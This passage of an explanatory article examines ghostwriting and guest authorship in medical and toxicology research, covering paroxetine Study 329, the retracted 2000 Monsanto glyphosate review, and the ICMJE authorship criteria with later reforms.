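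In February 1999 Keller wrote to Laden that she had done "a superb job" on an early draft, and enclosed "rather minor changes" from himself and two colleagues. McHenry and Jureidini compared the drafts and the notes in the margins and concluded that at least ten of the clinicians had added nothing recognisable to the content. One had become an author because he coordinated the work and recruited patients at two sites.

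The first draft's title page listed Laden as having prepared the manuscript for McCafferty. In the published paper, the authors thanked Laden for "editorial assistance". They disclosed the company's financial support but not that it had paid her firm to write the paper.

### How "emotional lability" hid suicidal behaviour

When something went wrong with a patient, the doctor at the centre described it in a few words on a form. Company staff then replaced each description with a standard term from an in-house dictionary, to count similar events together. They mostly recorded suicidal thoughts, threats and overdoses as "emotional lability". Doctors ordinarily use that term for rapid changes of mood, so a reader who saw it in a table would have assumed that the teenagers were moody.

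Other choices made the problem even harder to see. The 2001 paper listed only adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients, so an event could be left out if coders split it among several terms. The authors also counted emotional lability as a "nervous system" event, together with headache and dizziness, which were common in all three groups. By their count, the paroxetine group had 115 nervous system events and the placebo group had 65. Without the headaches and dizziness, the totals are 61 and 15.

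Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' own words using the dictionary that regulators now use, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm or attempted suicide. Part of the rise from 5 patients to 11 comes from this recoding, and another part comes from including the weeks when patients were coming off the drug, which the original authors had left out. The team published its notes on every case and accepted that others might classify some of them differently.

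Keller, Birmaher and colleagues object that the newer dictionary did not exist when they did their study, that the team relabelled events arbitrarily, and that it knew which drug each patient had taken. The team says it coded the descriptions before adding the drug names. The original authors also cite an analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that found no statistically significant increase in suicidality in Study 329. The plausible range for the relative risk was 0.42 to 33.21, so the trial alone could not rule out either a risk less than half that on placebo or one thirty times as high. When the FDA pooled the trials of similar antidepressants in young people, the risk on the drugs was about twice that on placebo.

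### What the signatories had seen

All the authors certified in print that they had access to the data. Neal Ryan, the second author, later testified that none of the psychiatrists had seen the raw clinical trial data, according to Murgatroyd's complaint. In a comment on Healy's blog post *Study 329* (2015), McHenry wrote that Keller testified he had not verified the data because he does not like to review pages and pages of numbers. The contract that investigators had signed gave the company ownership of the data and a veto over publication.

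The investigators had met their own patients, but the 12 centres averaged only about 23 of the 275 patients each, divided among three treatments whose identity the doctors did not know. The reanalysis found 11 suicidal or self-injuring patients on paroxetine, fewer than one per centre. A psychiatrist who remembered one overdose would have had no reason to suspect a pattern, which was visible only to someone with the records from every centre.

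Those records were hard to get through even for determined readers. GSK eventually gave Le Noury and colleagues access to about 77,000 pages of forms on individual patients, but only through a remote connection that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Reviewing the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, took them about a thousand hours. Among the 31 who had taken paroxetine, they found 23 adverse events that were missing from the listings in the company's report. An author who had asked for and read the full report would therefore still have had incomplete information about adverse events.

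The authors have less excuse for misreporting efficacy, because the failed primary outcomes were in the report and in the final paper's own table. At least one of the journal's peer reviewers questioned the strong claims. An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 called it a "failed trial", as Retraction Watch reported. A staff member at the company's public relations firm wrote in 2001 that they had dropped plans for a media campaign after seeing the results, because the study "did not really show Paxil was effective". The company's marketing department still told its sales representatives that the trial had demonstrated "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

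Twenty-two names are safer than one only if the checks are independent, though readers tend to assume they always are. If 20 people examine the evidence separately and each has a 30% chance of catching a particular error, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But if all 20 work from the same draft, and it leaves out the evidence of the error, none of them can catch it. A long list of names can even make things worse, because each signatory can assume that someone else has looked. None of the outside authors on Study 329 had examined the records, so the names on the paper did not provide even one check of the harms. ICMJE addressed authors' access to data in a January 2026 rule.

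Keller seems to have realised late how little he knew. In October 1998, two months before Laden's first draft, company staff wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work. Keller first learned of this in 2004 and, according to the complaint, then emailed GSK to ask why "we" had judged the study positive in 2001 if the company had judged it negative in 1998.

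### The authors' reply

Nine of the 22 authors, including Keller and Ryan, rejected the reanalysis in a September 2015 letter, which Healy published in full. They called the word "misreported" pejorative and wrong. They also denied that any of the drafting was ghostwriting and said the academic investigators had mainly written the report, "with industry collaboration". A tenth author joined them in a longer response in 2016.

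The denial has some basis on a strict definition of ghostwriting, since the acknowledgements did name Laden. Healy calls that a fig leaf. For him, the ghostly part is the presence of authors who never had access to the data and can support their claims only by assertion. The testimony conflicts on who wrote the first draft. Ryan credited Keller, who described Laden's part as typing the words that followed from discussion. Laden testified that she wrote it alone, before speaking to Keller, and both McCafferty and Michael Strober, the third author, supported her account of who wrote it.

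The authors don't claim in either letter to have examined the patients' records before they signed. In discussing the reanalysis, they make the fair point that there is no single correct way to reanalyse a trial. Healy agreed, and argued that the data from all trials should therefore be published so that others can try reanalysing them.

### From criticism to an expression of concern

Jureidini and a colleague criticised the paper in the journal itself in 2003. In his complaint, Murgatroyd dates the first formal request for retraction to 2010, but his *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026), a letter to the US National Library of Medicine, lists requests in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. The journal's editor, Andrés Martin, completed an inquiry in July 2010 and decided that no action was necessary. He did not publish his findings.

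Other researchers kept citing the trial as a success. McHenry and Jureidini found 153 articles that discussed its efficacy results. Of these, 68 repeated the false claim that paroxetine had worked and another 54 were likely to leave readers with that impression. Only 31 reported the results accurately.

In 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion in a settlement with the US government that also covered other matters. The government alleged, among other things, that the company had helped to prepare, publish and distribute "a misleading medical journal article", the 2001 paper. Jureidini asked again for a retraction, and the journal replied that the matter was "complete".

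GSK continued to defend the paper after its guilty plea. In correspondence with the reanalysis team, it maintained that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors", a defense that could shift responsibility to the people who had signed it. Keller, the lead signatory, suggested to *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that Glaxo was responsible for any misrepresentation of the article to sell Paxil, according to McHenry.

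The journal took its first public step on 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern to the paper. Murgatroyd's complaint against the journal's owner, the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, and its publisher, Elsevier, was dated 22 days earlier. He and Jureidini believe the lawsuit prompted the notice, but the academy would not discuss its reasons, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*. Peter Doshi, an editor at *The BMJ*, called the notice "devoid of detail". It alerts readers to "concerns that have been raised" without specifying any.

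Murgatroyd had sued under a consumer protection law, arguing that a journal deceives its customers when it sells a false article for $41.50. On 24 March 2026 Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case because Murgatroyd had not shown that the article was a consumer good, meaning something people normally buy for personal or household use. The judge did not decide whether the article is misleading. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) adds that Murgatroyd may file again with a different legal argument. The journal's review was still open that April, and the journal does not appear to have announced an outcome by late 2026.

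## The Monsanto glyphosate review: published in 2000, retracted in 2025

In 2025 a journal retracted a review of the weedkiller glyphosate, mainly because employees of the manufacturer, Monsanto, had apparently helped to write it and were not named as authors. The journal did not show that the review's conclusion was wrong. Study 329 has still not been retracted by its own journal, eleven years after outside researchers showed that the study's conclusion was wrong.

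Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup. In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of its safety by three scientists from outside the company: Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College; Robert Kroes, a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht; and Ian Munro, a toxicologist at the Canadian firm Cantox. After considering cancer, reproduction and the hormone system, they concluded that Roundup, used as expected, "does not pose a health risk to humans".

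Scientists still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in Europe, Canada and Japan have judged it safe at the doses people encounter. PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (December 2026) describes a similar split.

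### What the emails show

Farmers and others sued Monsanto, claiming that Roundup had caused their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. Internal company documents from the case became public in March 2017 (Fortune, 2017).

In an email on 25 May 2000, a month after the review appeared, Monsanto government affairs official Lisa Drake credited the publication to seven employees and praised their "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". She expected the review to become "the" reference on glyphosate safety. Monsanto planned to use it to defend Roundup worldwide and to compete with makers of generic versions. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) also quotes an executive who asked whether eight people who had worked on the research papers could have Roundup polo shirts.

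In the better-known email, from 2015, William Heydens proposed having outsiders sign a paper by Monsanto staff, as with the 2000 review. He mentioned "keeping the cost down" as the advantage. Heydens was in a position to know how the review was written, because its acknowledgements name him.

Neither email shows who wrote which passage, or how much Williams, Kroes and Munro changed. Monsanto's involvement in a paper is also not enough to assume that the company ghostwrote it. *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2024), a peer-reviewed analysis, covers three review articles and a five-article journal supplement. It reports clear evidence in only two cases that non-authors drafted the manuscript, and no evidence that any outside author contributed too little to qualify for authorship. More often, Monsanto controlled the content in subtler ways, and the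 bylines understated its role.

The 2000 review acknowledged Monsanto's help. The authors thanked the company's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and for many discussions, disclosed that the company had shared data, and named "key personnel at Monsanto who provided scientific support". They did not mention that anyone at Monsanto had written any of the text, so an attentive reader would still have thought that the three authors wrote the review.

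### Citations before and after the exposure

Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced the review's later use in research papers, government documents and Wikipedia. They published the results in *Environmental Science & Policy* in 2025 and summarised them in an Undark essay, *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*.

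The review is among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate. Citation counts vary by database. Retraction Watch gives 614, while the toxicologist Ian Shaw counts 1,311 in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. Kaurov and Oreskes found that the vast majority of papers citing the review did not mention its doubtful origins. Researchers could hardly have done so before the emails became public in 2017, so the later citations are more telling. Public health agencies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, continued to cite the review without a caveat. In 2024, seven years after the emails became public, Health New Zealand still used it in a guide for officials who investigate drifting farm chemicals, to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity. That statement is about short-term poisoning, not cancer, and may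 well be right.

An older example shows how the byline gave the review credibility. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited the review in answering a question about glyphosate and cancer, and added that reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists and risk assessment specialists" were the most credible sources available.

Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about who had written the review, but higher-level editors kept the notes out. They defended the citation by arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published the paper and had never retracted it. One user complained on a discussion page that a man at a safety meeting for farmers in southern France had quoted the Wikipedia article as saying that glyphosate does not cause cancer and is less dangerous than table salt.

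A citation does not prove influence, though. The EPA cited the review, but a spokesman told The New Lede that the agency had examined more than 6,000 studies and had never relied on this article for its conclusions. Shaw's argument that the review influenced a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's regulator also rests on a citation. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist at the University of Auckland, welcomed the retraction but thought the review's effect on current decisions was probably minimal. The review probably mattered most to people who could not read thousands of studies themselves, such as local health officials, Wikipedia's readers and farmers.

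### Why the retraction took eight years

Apparently nobody asked the journal to retract the review until Kaurov and Oreskes did on 25 July 2025. They were studying ghostwriting in general, and Kaurov said in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* that "this was just a random paper". They had assumed that other people had already asked. Martin van den Berg, a co-editor-in-chief who took over long after 2000, told Retraction Watch that theirs was the first complaint he had received. He said the journal could have retracted the paper in 2017, but "two parallel information streams" had not connected.

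The delay in retracting the paper made further delay more likely. Wikipedia's editors treated the lack of a retraction as a reason to trust the paper, when it only meant that nobody had complained to the journal.

New York Medical College told *Science* in 2017 that a quick review had found "no evidence" that Williams had violated its policy against signing ghostwritten papers. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers with Williams among the authors received an expression of concern and lengthy corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's involvement. Action was therefore possible within about a year of the documents' release.

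The investigation took a month once van den Berg had the request. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not reply to him. The retraction notice, more than 1,000 words long, appeared in November 2025. Most of van den Berg's concerns were about Monsanto employees who had apparently co-written the article without being credited as authors. According to *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, he added that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. He also objected that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

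### The case for reversing the retraction

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the company's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgements disclosed it properly. A group of 66 researchers goes further, arguing in a July 2026 editorial that the journal should reinstate the paper (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). Their leader, Christopher Borgert, is a pharmacologist and consultant in Florida whose clients have included Monsanto and Bayer.

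Their main argument is that van den Berg identified no fraud and no scientific flaw. They say the long-term studies he faulted the review for omitting belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that Monsanto had no right to share them, and that the review disclosed this. Later assessors who had access to those studies reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, and that its reviewers had understood Monsanto's role from the paper's declaration.

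This is a good answer to the charge that the authors picked only favourable studies. But it means that, on cancer, three supposedly independent experts worked from the evidence that the manufacturer could give them. Some of the later support is also less independent than it sounds. A 2015 review that Borgert and colleagues rely on has a Monsanto employee among its authors. Another review they rely on, from 2016, has Williams as its first author, and its journal issued a correction in 2018. The regulators' assessments are much better support than these two reviews.

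The group also makes two fair criticisms of the investigation. Van den Berg apparently did not contact the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgements, or a colleague of Munro's whom the review also names, any of whom might have explained who wrote what. His co-editors also did not sign the notice. The editorial is less persuasive when it questions the critics' motives by pointing out that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study and that neither is a toxicologist, since these facts don't change what Drake and Heydens wrote.

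In Undark's interview *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper*, Borgert said he would expect Monsanto staff to have given the authors written summaries of the studies, and that he would not necessarily call this ghostwriting. He added that people who knew Williams well would laugh at the idea that anyone could put words in his mouth. The interviewer then asked him to suppose that Heydens's email was literally true. Borgert replied that, even by the standards of the time, the Monsanto employees "probably should have been authors", but he still declined to call it ghostwriting because the acknowledgements named them. He said that he himself "wouldn't ever write a paper that way."

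The 66 signatories were more open about their own drafting, disclosing that they had used AI to combine their summaries of the issues into a rough first draft. Ten of them also declared interests such as consulting on glyphosate or taking part in legal or regulatory proceedings.

### Does hidden authorship justify retraction?

Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, told the Science Media Centre that unclear authorship does not automatically make results wrong, and that many other papers and government reviews support glyphosate's safety. Retraction can mislead readers, many of whom will assume that the journal found an error or even that glyphosate is dangerous. Borgert and colleagues would rather critics published a scientific rebuttal.

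That demand would be reasonable if readers could check the review for themselves, but its conclusions about cancer rested on unpublished company studies. Most readers could not look up the evidence and had to trust the authors' reading of it. The review's main contribution was the judgement of three outside experts, and the emails give reason to doubt that the judgement was theirs. Because so few readers could check the evidence, the lack of a published rebuttal, which Borgert and colleagues call remarkable, is only weak evidence that the review was right.

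Van den Berg could have corrected the paper instead, as happened with the three others in 2018. But a correction would have needed to state who wrote what. Two of the authors were dead, the third did not answer, and Bayer denies that its staff were authors. Van den Berg should probably have asked the Monsanto scientists anyway, and he could have issued an expression of concern while he waited. If they had given a full account of the drafting, a corrected byline might have been enough.

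Without such an account, the retraction seems justified because the journal could no longer assure readers that the judgement in the review was the named authors' own. The retraction is not evidence about glyphosate itself, and regulators who have examined the underlying studies lose no evidence because of it. The argument for retraction is weaker when a paper's data and methods are public, since other researchers could repeat the analysis and see whether the hidden author had distorted it. In that case, naming the real authors and their employer would usually be enough.

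Shaw proposed that someone without a stake in the result should review the same data. Nobody has shown that the 2000 review was wrong, but that does not amount to an independent check of its conclusions.

Van den Berg has refused to reverse his decision. He says he made it independently and under the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals.

### Two more papers under investigation

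In June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it was investigating two more glyphosate papers, both from *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*. Larry Kier and David Kirkland signed the first, in 2013, and the toxicologist Helmut Greim led the second, the 2015 review that Borgert and colleagues cite. Kaurov thinks both matter more to regulation than the 2000 review, and the EPA cited them together in a 2018 document. Taylor & Francis had apparently announced no outcome by early December 2026.

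Heydens mentioned Greim, Kier and Kirkland in his 2015 email, but as people whose names might go on a paper that Monsanto was still planning, so the email does not show who wrote the papers they had already signed. Kirkland says that the 2013 paper "was not ghostwritten" and that he deliberately ignored the manufacturers' suggestions. The EPA seems to have believed otherwise. *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, summarises a *Mother Jones* report on an internal EPA memo. According to that report, the agency has known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the paper, but it never told the public and continued to rely on it.

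The Greim paper raises a different problem, because it named David Saltmiras as an author and identified him as a Monsanto employee. Yet in an August 2015 memo, Saltmiras listed ghostwriting among his own work on glyphosate. If he wrote most of the paper, his co-authors may have been guest authors. One co-author, Christian Strupp, told Retraction Watch that they stand by the paper's scientific integrity.

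Greim also signed the editorial defending the 2000 review. So did Roger McClellan, who edited *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* when it published both papers, and Peter Boogaard, its current editor. The publisher's ethics team is running the investigation.

Later that June, the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Bayer in a case about whether Roundup should have carried a cancer warning. The ruling restricts thousands of similar lawsuits, because the EPA had found no cancer risk. In Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026), the reporter Nate Halverson argues that ghostwritten studies influenced the court's decision through the EPA's assessment. They could have changed the result only if the EPA would have reached a different conclusion without them, which nobody has shown. Gillam (2026), in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller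 Safety*, reports that US officials expanded their scientific review of glyphosate in September.

The ruling may also make hidden authorship harder to discover. John Ioannidis of Stanford University told AFP, in a report carried by TerraDaily, that he was sure many such papers exist but that they are "very difficult to unearth" except through litigation. The Monsanto emails came from the kind of lawsuit that the court has now restricted.

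## The ICMJE authorship criteria and other reforms after the scandals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) first issued written guidance on authorship in 1985, before any of the papers on Prempro, paroxetine, Vioxx and glyphosate came out. Editors have since tightened the rules, and companies, lawmakers and universities have added their own, but a guest author can still claim to meet most of them.

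### The four criteria

ICMJE now recommends that journals treat someone as an author only if that person has done all of the following:

1. made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
2. drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content
3. given final approval to the version that the journal will publish
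4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity

Everyone who meets all four ICMJE criteria should be listed as an author, and contributors who meet fewer should be named in the acknowledgements. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for which part of the work.

ICMJE had three authorship criteria until August 2013, when it added a fourth. It did so because some authors had been unable or unwilling to answer questions about possible misconduct in papers they had signed, according to *Authorship: from credit to accountability*, an article from a network of journal editors. Earlier guidance had asked authors to take responsibility for "appropriate portions of the content", so a psychiatrist who signed a trial report could say that the statistics were someone else's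 job. Under the fourth criterion, the psychiatrist must make sure someone investigates any question about the statistics, but doesn't have to be able to redo them.

The second criterion has become easier to meet. Under the 2019 version, which BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship* reproduces, an author who had not drafted the work could meet it only by "revising it critically". The current version replaces "revising" with "reviewing". The change is fair to a careful author who finds nothing to correct, but it also lets someone meet the criterion without changing the draft.

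### How a guest author can claim to meet them

Matheson, who had worked as a medical writer for 15 years, argued in *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship* (2011) that drug companies had turned the criteria to their advantage. For example, a company might design a trial, do most of the analysis and write the whole paper, while an academic helps to interpret the results, revises a draft and gives final approval. The academic meets all three criteria in force in 2011. Nobody at the company meets the third, because the company has handed over final approval, and a hired writer who only wrote fails the first, so only the academic is entitled to be an author.

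Matheson says companies commonly hand over final approval for this reason. He bases this on his own experience and industry documents, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

His academic does some real work. Dr Hale, who changed an adjective in the invented blood-pressure paper, did almost none, but could still make a case for authorship. Hale read the company's tables and agreed with what they showed, which is interpretation of a kind, and also read and approved the draft. Stern and Lemmens hold instead that someone who reads an article and offers minor comments has contributed nothing substantial. They are probably right about what ICMJE intended, but ICMJE does not say how much is substantial, and the authors themselves decide.

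Under the fourth criterion, Hale can no longer disown the company's part of the work. But the criterion requires only a promise about the future, which an author can make without having checked anything. A journal finds out whether the author will keep the promise only if someone later asks a question about the work.

In a second review of the rules, *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, Matheson (2016) credited them with pushing authors to check their papers and with opposing guest authorship, but still thought they suited marketers. He wrote that many academics on industry papers contribute enough to qualify as authors, but that if they were unavailable, the company would recruit others and publish much the same article. He proposed naming the company in the byline or title, where readers would see it first.

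### What the other reforms show readers

Contributor statements list what each person did. In 1997 Rennie, an editor at JAMA, and two colleagues proposed them, along with a "guarantor" who would answer for the whole paper. ICMJE had adopted contributor lists by 2003. CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles, followed in 2015, according to *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms*. Matheson points out that CRediT has no role for starting the project, owning the data or marketing the product, which are the things a drug company does.

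These statements can expose a guest author if they are filled in honestly and someone reads them. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 67 of 201 researchers described contributions that did not qualify them for authorship.

Under the ICMJE criteria, writing help alone does not earn authorship. Journals also ask authors to acknowledge medical writers and say who paid them. Readers can then learn that a professional writer was involved, though often only from small print, but they rarely learn whether that person corrected the grammar or wrote the first draft.

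Good Publication Practice is a set of voluntary guidelines for drug companies, first published in 2003. Under them, companies should apply the same authorship criteria to their own staff as to outsiders, and make clear what part they played in the analysis and writing. By early 2007 only six companies had endorsed the guidelines, according to *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007). Under the current edition, from 2022, medical writers are contributors to a paper who belong in the acknowledgements.

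Trial registration has probably helped readers more than any of these reforms. Since 2005 ICMJE has required researchers to register a clinical trial in a public database by the time the first patient enrols, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory and required companies to post results. Outsiders can see that a trial exists and compare its planned outcomes with those in the paper, without taking the authors' word for the plan. If Study 329 had been in such a database, any reader could have noticed that the published paper relied on measures the plan did not contain. Registration cannot show who wrote a paper or stop its authors from presenting the results too favourably.

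The ICMJE asks authors to report their financial ties on a detailed form, and the US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 makes drug companies report what they pay doctors. The ICMJE form covers only authors, so a writer who is not listed as an author discloses nothing. Neither measure would have revealed who wrote the Prempro papers, whose signatories apparently received no fee for signing.

Universities were slower to act. Lacasse and Leo (2010), in *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*, looked up the published policies of the 50 top-ranked centres. Ten banned ghostwriting by name, and three more banned it in effect by requiring authors to contribute substantially and all substantial contributors to be listed as authors. Twenty-six had no published policy on authorship. *The New York Times* had reported that Duke University had a ban, but Duke's policy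 covered only courtesy authorship, so a professor could comply with it and still leave a company's writer off the byline.

Lacasse and Leo proposed a model policy that closes both gaps. It includes the sentence "Making minor revisions to a manuscript does not qualify as authorship", which is clearer than anything in ICMJE's four criteria. They also wanted a few months of amnesty for academics who came forward, followed by the same penalties as for plagiarism. Their survey is now 16 years old, and more universities may well have adopted bans since.

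### The 2026 rule on access to data

None of these reforms required anyone outside the company to look at a trial's data. According to Matheson, in 2016 ICMJE asked only that academic authors be able to get the data if they wanted it, and many saw only a summary the company had prepared.

ICMJE (2026) went further in its January revision, which also added a section on AI. When academics and a company work together, ICMJE now expects at least one academic author to have looked at the primary data and to be able to help analyse them. All authors should be able to review the data, and research contracts should guarantee them access. Editors may ask which authors had access to the data and who helped analyse them.

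One Study 329 author testified that none of the psychiatrists who signed the paper had seen the raw data. Under the new rule, at least one of the 20 outside authors should have seen it, and the journal's editor could have asked for that person's name.

The rule is still modest. An author can have access to data without studying it. ICMJE says only that editors "may" ask, so they don't have to. The academic who examines the data may have financial ties to the company. And because the rule is part of ICMJE's guidance on clinical trials, it seems to offer little help with review articles, such as the glyphosate paper and most of the Prempro papers.

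### How common ghost and guest authors are

Estimates range from under 1% of papers to over 90%, mostly because researchers have asked different questions. In the table, "guest" includes what many of these studies call honorary authors.

| Method | Sample | Papers with a ghost | Papers with a guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of authors, six medical journals, 1996 | 809 articles | 11% | 19% |
| Survey with the same questionnaire, 2008 | 630 articles | about 8% | about 18% |
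| Comparison of protocols with papers, trials approved in 1994–95 | 44 industry trials | 75% | not measured |
| Pooled health surveys, asked directly after a reminder of the ICMJE criteria | 4,272 respondents | not measured | 18% |
| Pooled health surveys, tasks compared with the ICMJE criteria | 5,111 respondents | not measured | 51% |
| Social scientists, tasks compared with the ICMJE criteria | about 1,880 papers | 3% | 43% |

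The first row comes from *Transgression in scientific communication*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011) reports that Joseph Wislar of the American Medical Association and three editors of its journal, JAMA, ran the 2008 survey. The split between ghost and guest authors in that row is from STIRF's *Ghost authorship of scientific articles is very common*. The figures for social scientists are from *And the credit goes to …* (2022).

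The 75% figure comes from Gøtzsche and colleagues' comparison of 44 trials, which Langdon-Neuner used to show that ghosts need not be writers. In 31 of the trials, the ghosts were statisticians. Only five protocols named the person who had written them. All five writers were company employees, and none appeared anywhere in the published papers, although one had been promised a place on the byline in the protocol. When the researchers also counted people who were thanked in a paper but should have been listed as authors, the figure rose to 91%.

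Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, noted that this definition followed ICMJE's only loosely. A statistician who ran the analysis but had no part in the manuscript would not qualify as an author under ICMJE's criteria, though ICMJE would still have wanted the paper to acknowledge that person. In three quarters of the trials, someone with a major role was missing even from the acknowledgements.

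Surveys find far fewer ghost authors, for several reasons. They cover editorials and university research as well as company trials. In the 1996 survey, about three in ten authors did not reply, and those who did may have been reluctant to admit to a hidden colleague. Some would not have known about one, because, as *Ghost Management* points out, a guest author may see too little of how a company produced the article to realise that the company managed it. Document comparison avoids these problems, but it finds only people who left a trace in the documents. None of the 44 protocols mentioned a medical writer, so the method could easily have missed hidden writers.

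Even among surveys, results depend heavily on wording. In *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, 14.7% of respondents said that a co-author had not done enough to deserve the byline. When the same respondents went through a list of tasks, 41.9% reported a co-author who had done only things that do not justify authorship, such as approving the manuscript. Many researchers evidently don't regard such a colleague as a guest author. The task-based figures are probably closer to ICMJE's definition. However, Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rate the certainty of nearly all this evidence as very low, and in 17 of their 19 surveys fewer than half of the people contacted replied.

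The share of articles with a ghost author, a guest author or both fell from 29.1% in 1996 to 21.0% in 2008, but this is weak evidence that the reforms helped. Bosch and colleagues add that ghost authors became rarer, while guest authors did not. The two surveys also covered different journals. The first used three large journals and three smaller ones, while EASE's *Inappropriate authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (2012) describes the second group as six leading general journals. One of them, *PLoS Medicine*, did not exist in 1996. The campaign against ghostwriting may also have made authors less willing to admit to it, which would lower the survey figure even if nothing else had changed. And when a journal persuades authors to acknowledge a writer, the paper no longer counts as ghostwritten, although the same person drafted it.

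Guest authorship may have declined later. In the task-based surveys, Meursinge Reynders and colleagues found that it fell by 1.3% a year between 2011 and 2021. They hope greater awareness explains the decline, but say they did not design their study to find the cause.

A newer count suggests that disclosure is common but patchy. Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, assembled 29,911 papers that companies had apparently commissioned. She found most of them by searching for acknowledgements of medical writing, so those papers all disclose it. The other 4,784 came from the websites of writing and research firms and from company lists in an archive of industry documents. Only 18% of these named such a firm in the acknowledgements and a third had one on the byline, so about half or more named none in either place. Not all of those were necessarily ghostwritten, because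 some of the firms also do research and an automated search can miss a name. Still, this count is a better guide to undisclosed help than asking authors.

### Should journals ban hired writers?

In 1995 JAMA printed an exchange on ghostwriting. DeBakey and DeBakey argued that journals should drive ghostwriters out of the profession, because writing a medical report is part of the thinking and can reveal a vague thesis or a faulty analysis. Two JAMA editors, Flanagin and Rennie, replied that many scientists need help with their prose and that journals should require them to disclose it. ICMJE's policy follows the editors in accepting such help if it is disclosed.

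The argument resumed in February 2009 with *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009), published in *PLoS Medicine*. In it, Gøtzsche called ghostwriting scientific misconduct. He would still allow hired writers, but wanted journals to make them authors. He argued that nobody can write a paper without judging and interpreting data, so the writer already qualifies for authorship. He said editors should ask who wrote the first draft, contact that person if their name is not on the byline, and refuse phrases such as "editorial assistance", which he called a euphemism.

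Five professional medical writers, led by Karen Woolley, defended the practice of acknowledging medical writers in papers. A nursing journal had announced in 2005 that it would reject manuscripts by medical writers, and the five warned other journals against copying it. They said that researchers may publish only half of their medical results in full, largely for lack of time, and that a ban would make this worse. They offered a checklist on which authors would name the writer and the source of funding, and confirm that they themselves had controlled the main points and the data. The five had an interest in the outcome, but unpublished trials do cause harm, and busy clinicians do struggle to write them up.

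Jerome Kassirer, a former journal editor, cautioned against heavy regulation because nobody knew how often ghostwriting happened or how much damage it did. He wrote that extreme cases are easy to condemn, but that it is harder to say whether a doctor may hire a science writer to conduct an interview and turn it into an article. He still wanted editors to ask who had designed the trial, done the statistics, written the manuscript and signed off on the final draft.

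A ban seems the weakest of these options. An editor cannot tell from the text who wrote it, so a ban would mainly stop the writers who are willing to be named. Gøtzsche's proposal would give readers more information than an acknowledgement does, and the journal *Neurology* has adopted a version of it. But the fourth criterion has made the proposal harder to reconcile with ICMJE's rules. In 2009 an author had to answer only for appropriate portions of a paper, which a writer could do. Few freelance writers could now promise to be accountable for a trial they had no part in running. A byline for the writer also would not show whether anyone had checked the company's tables.

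### Suing guest authors

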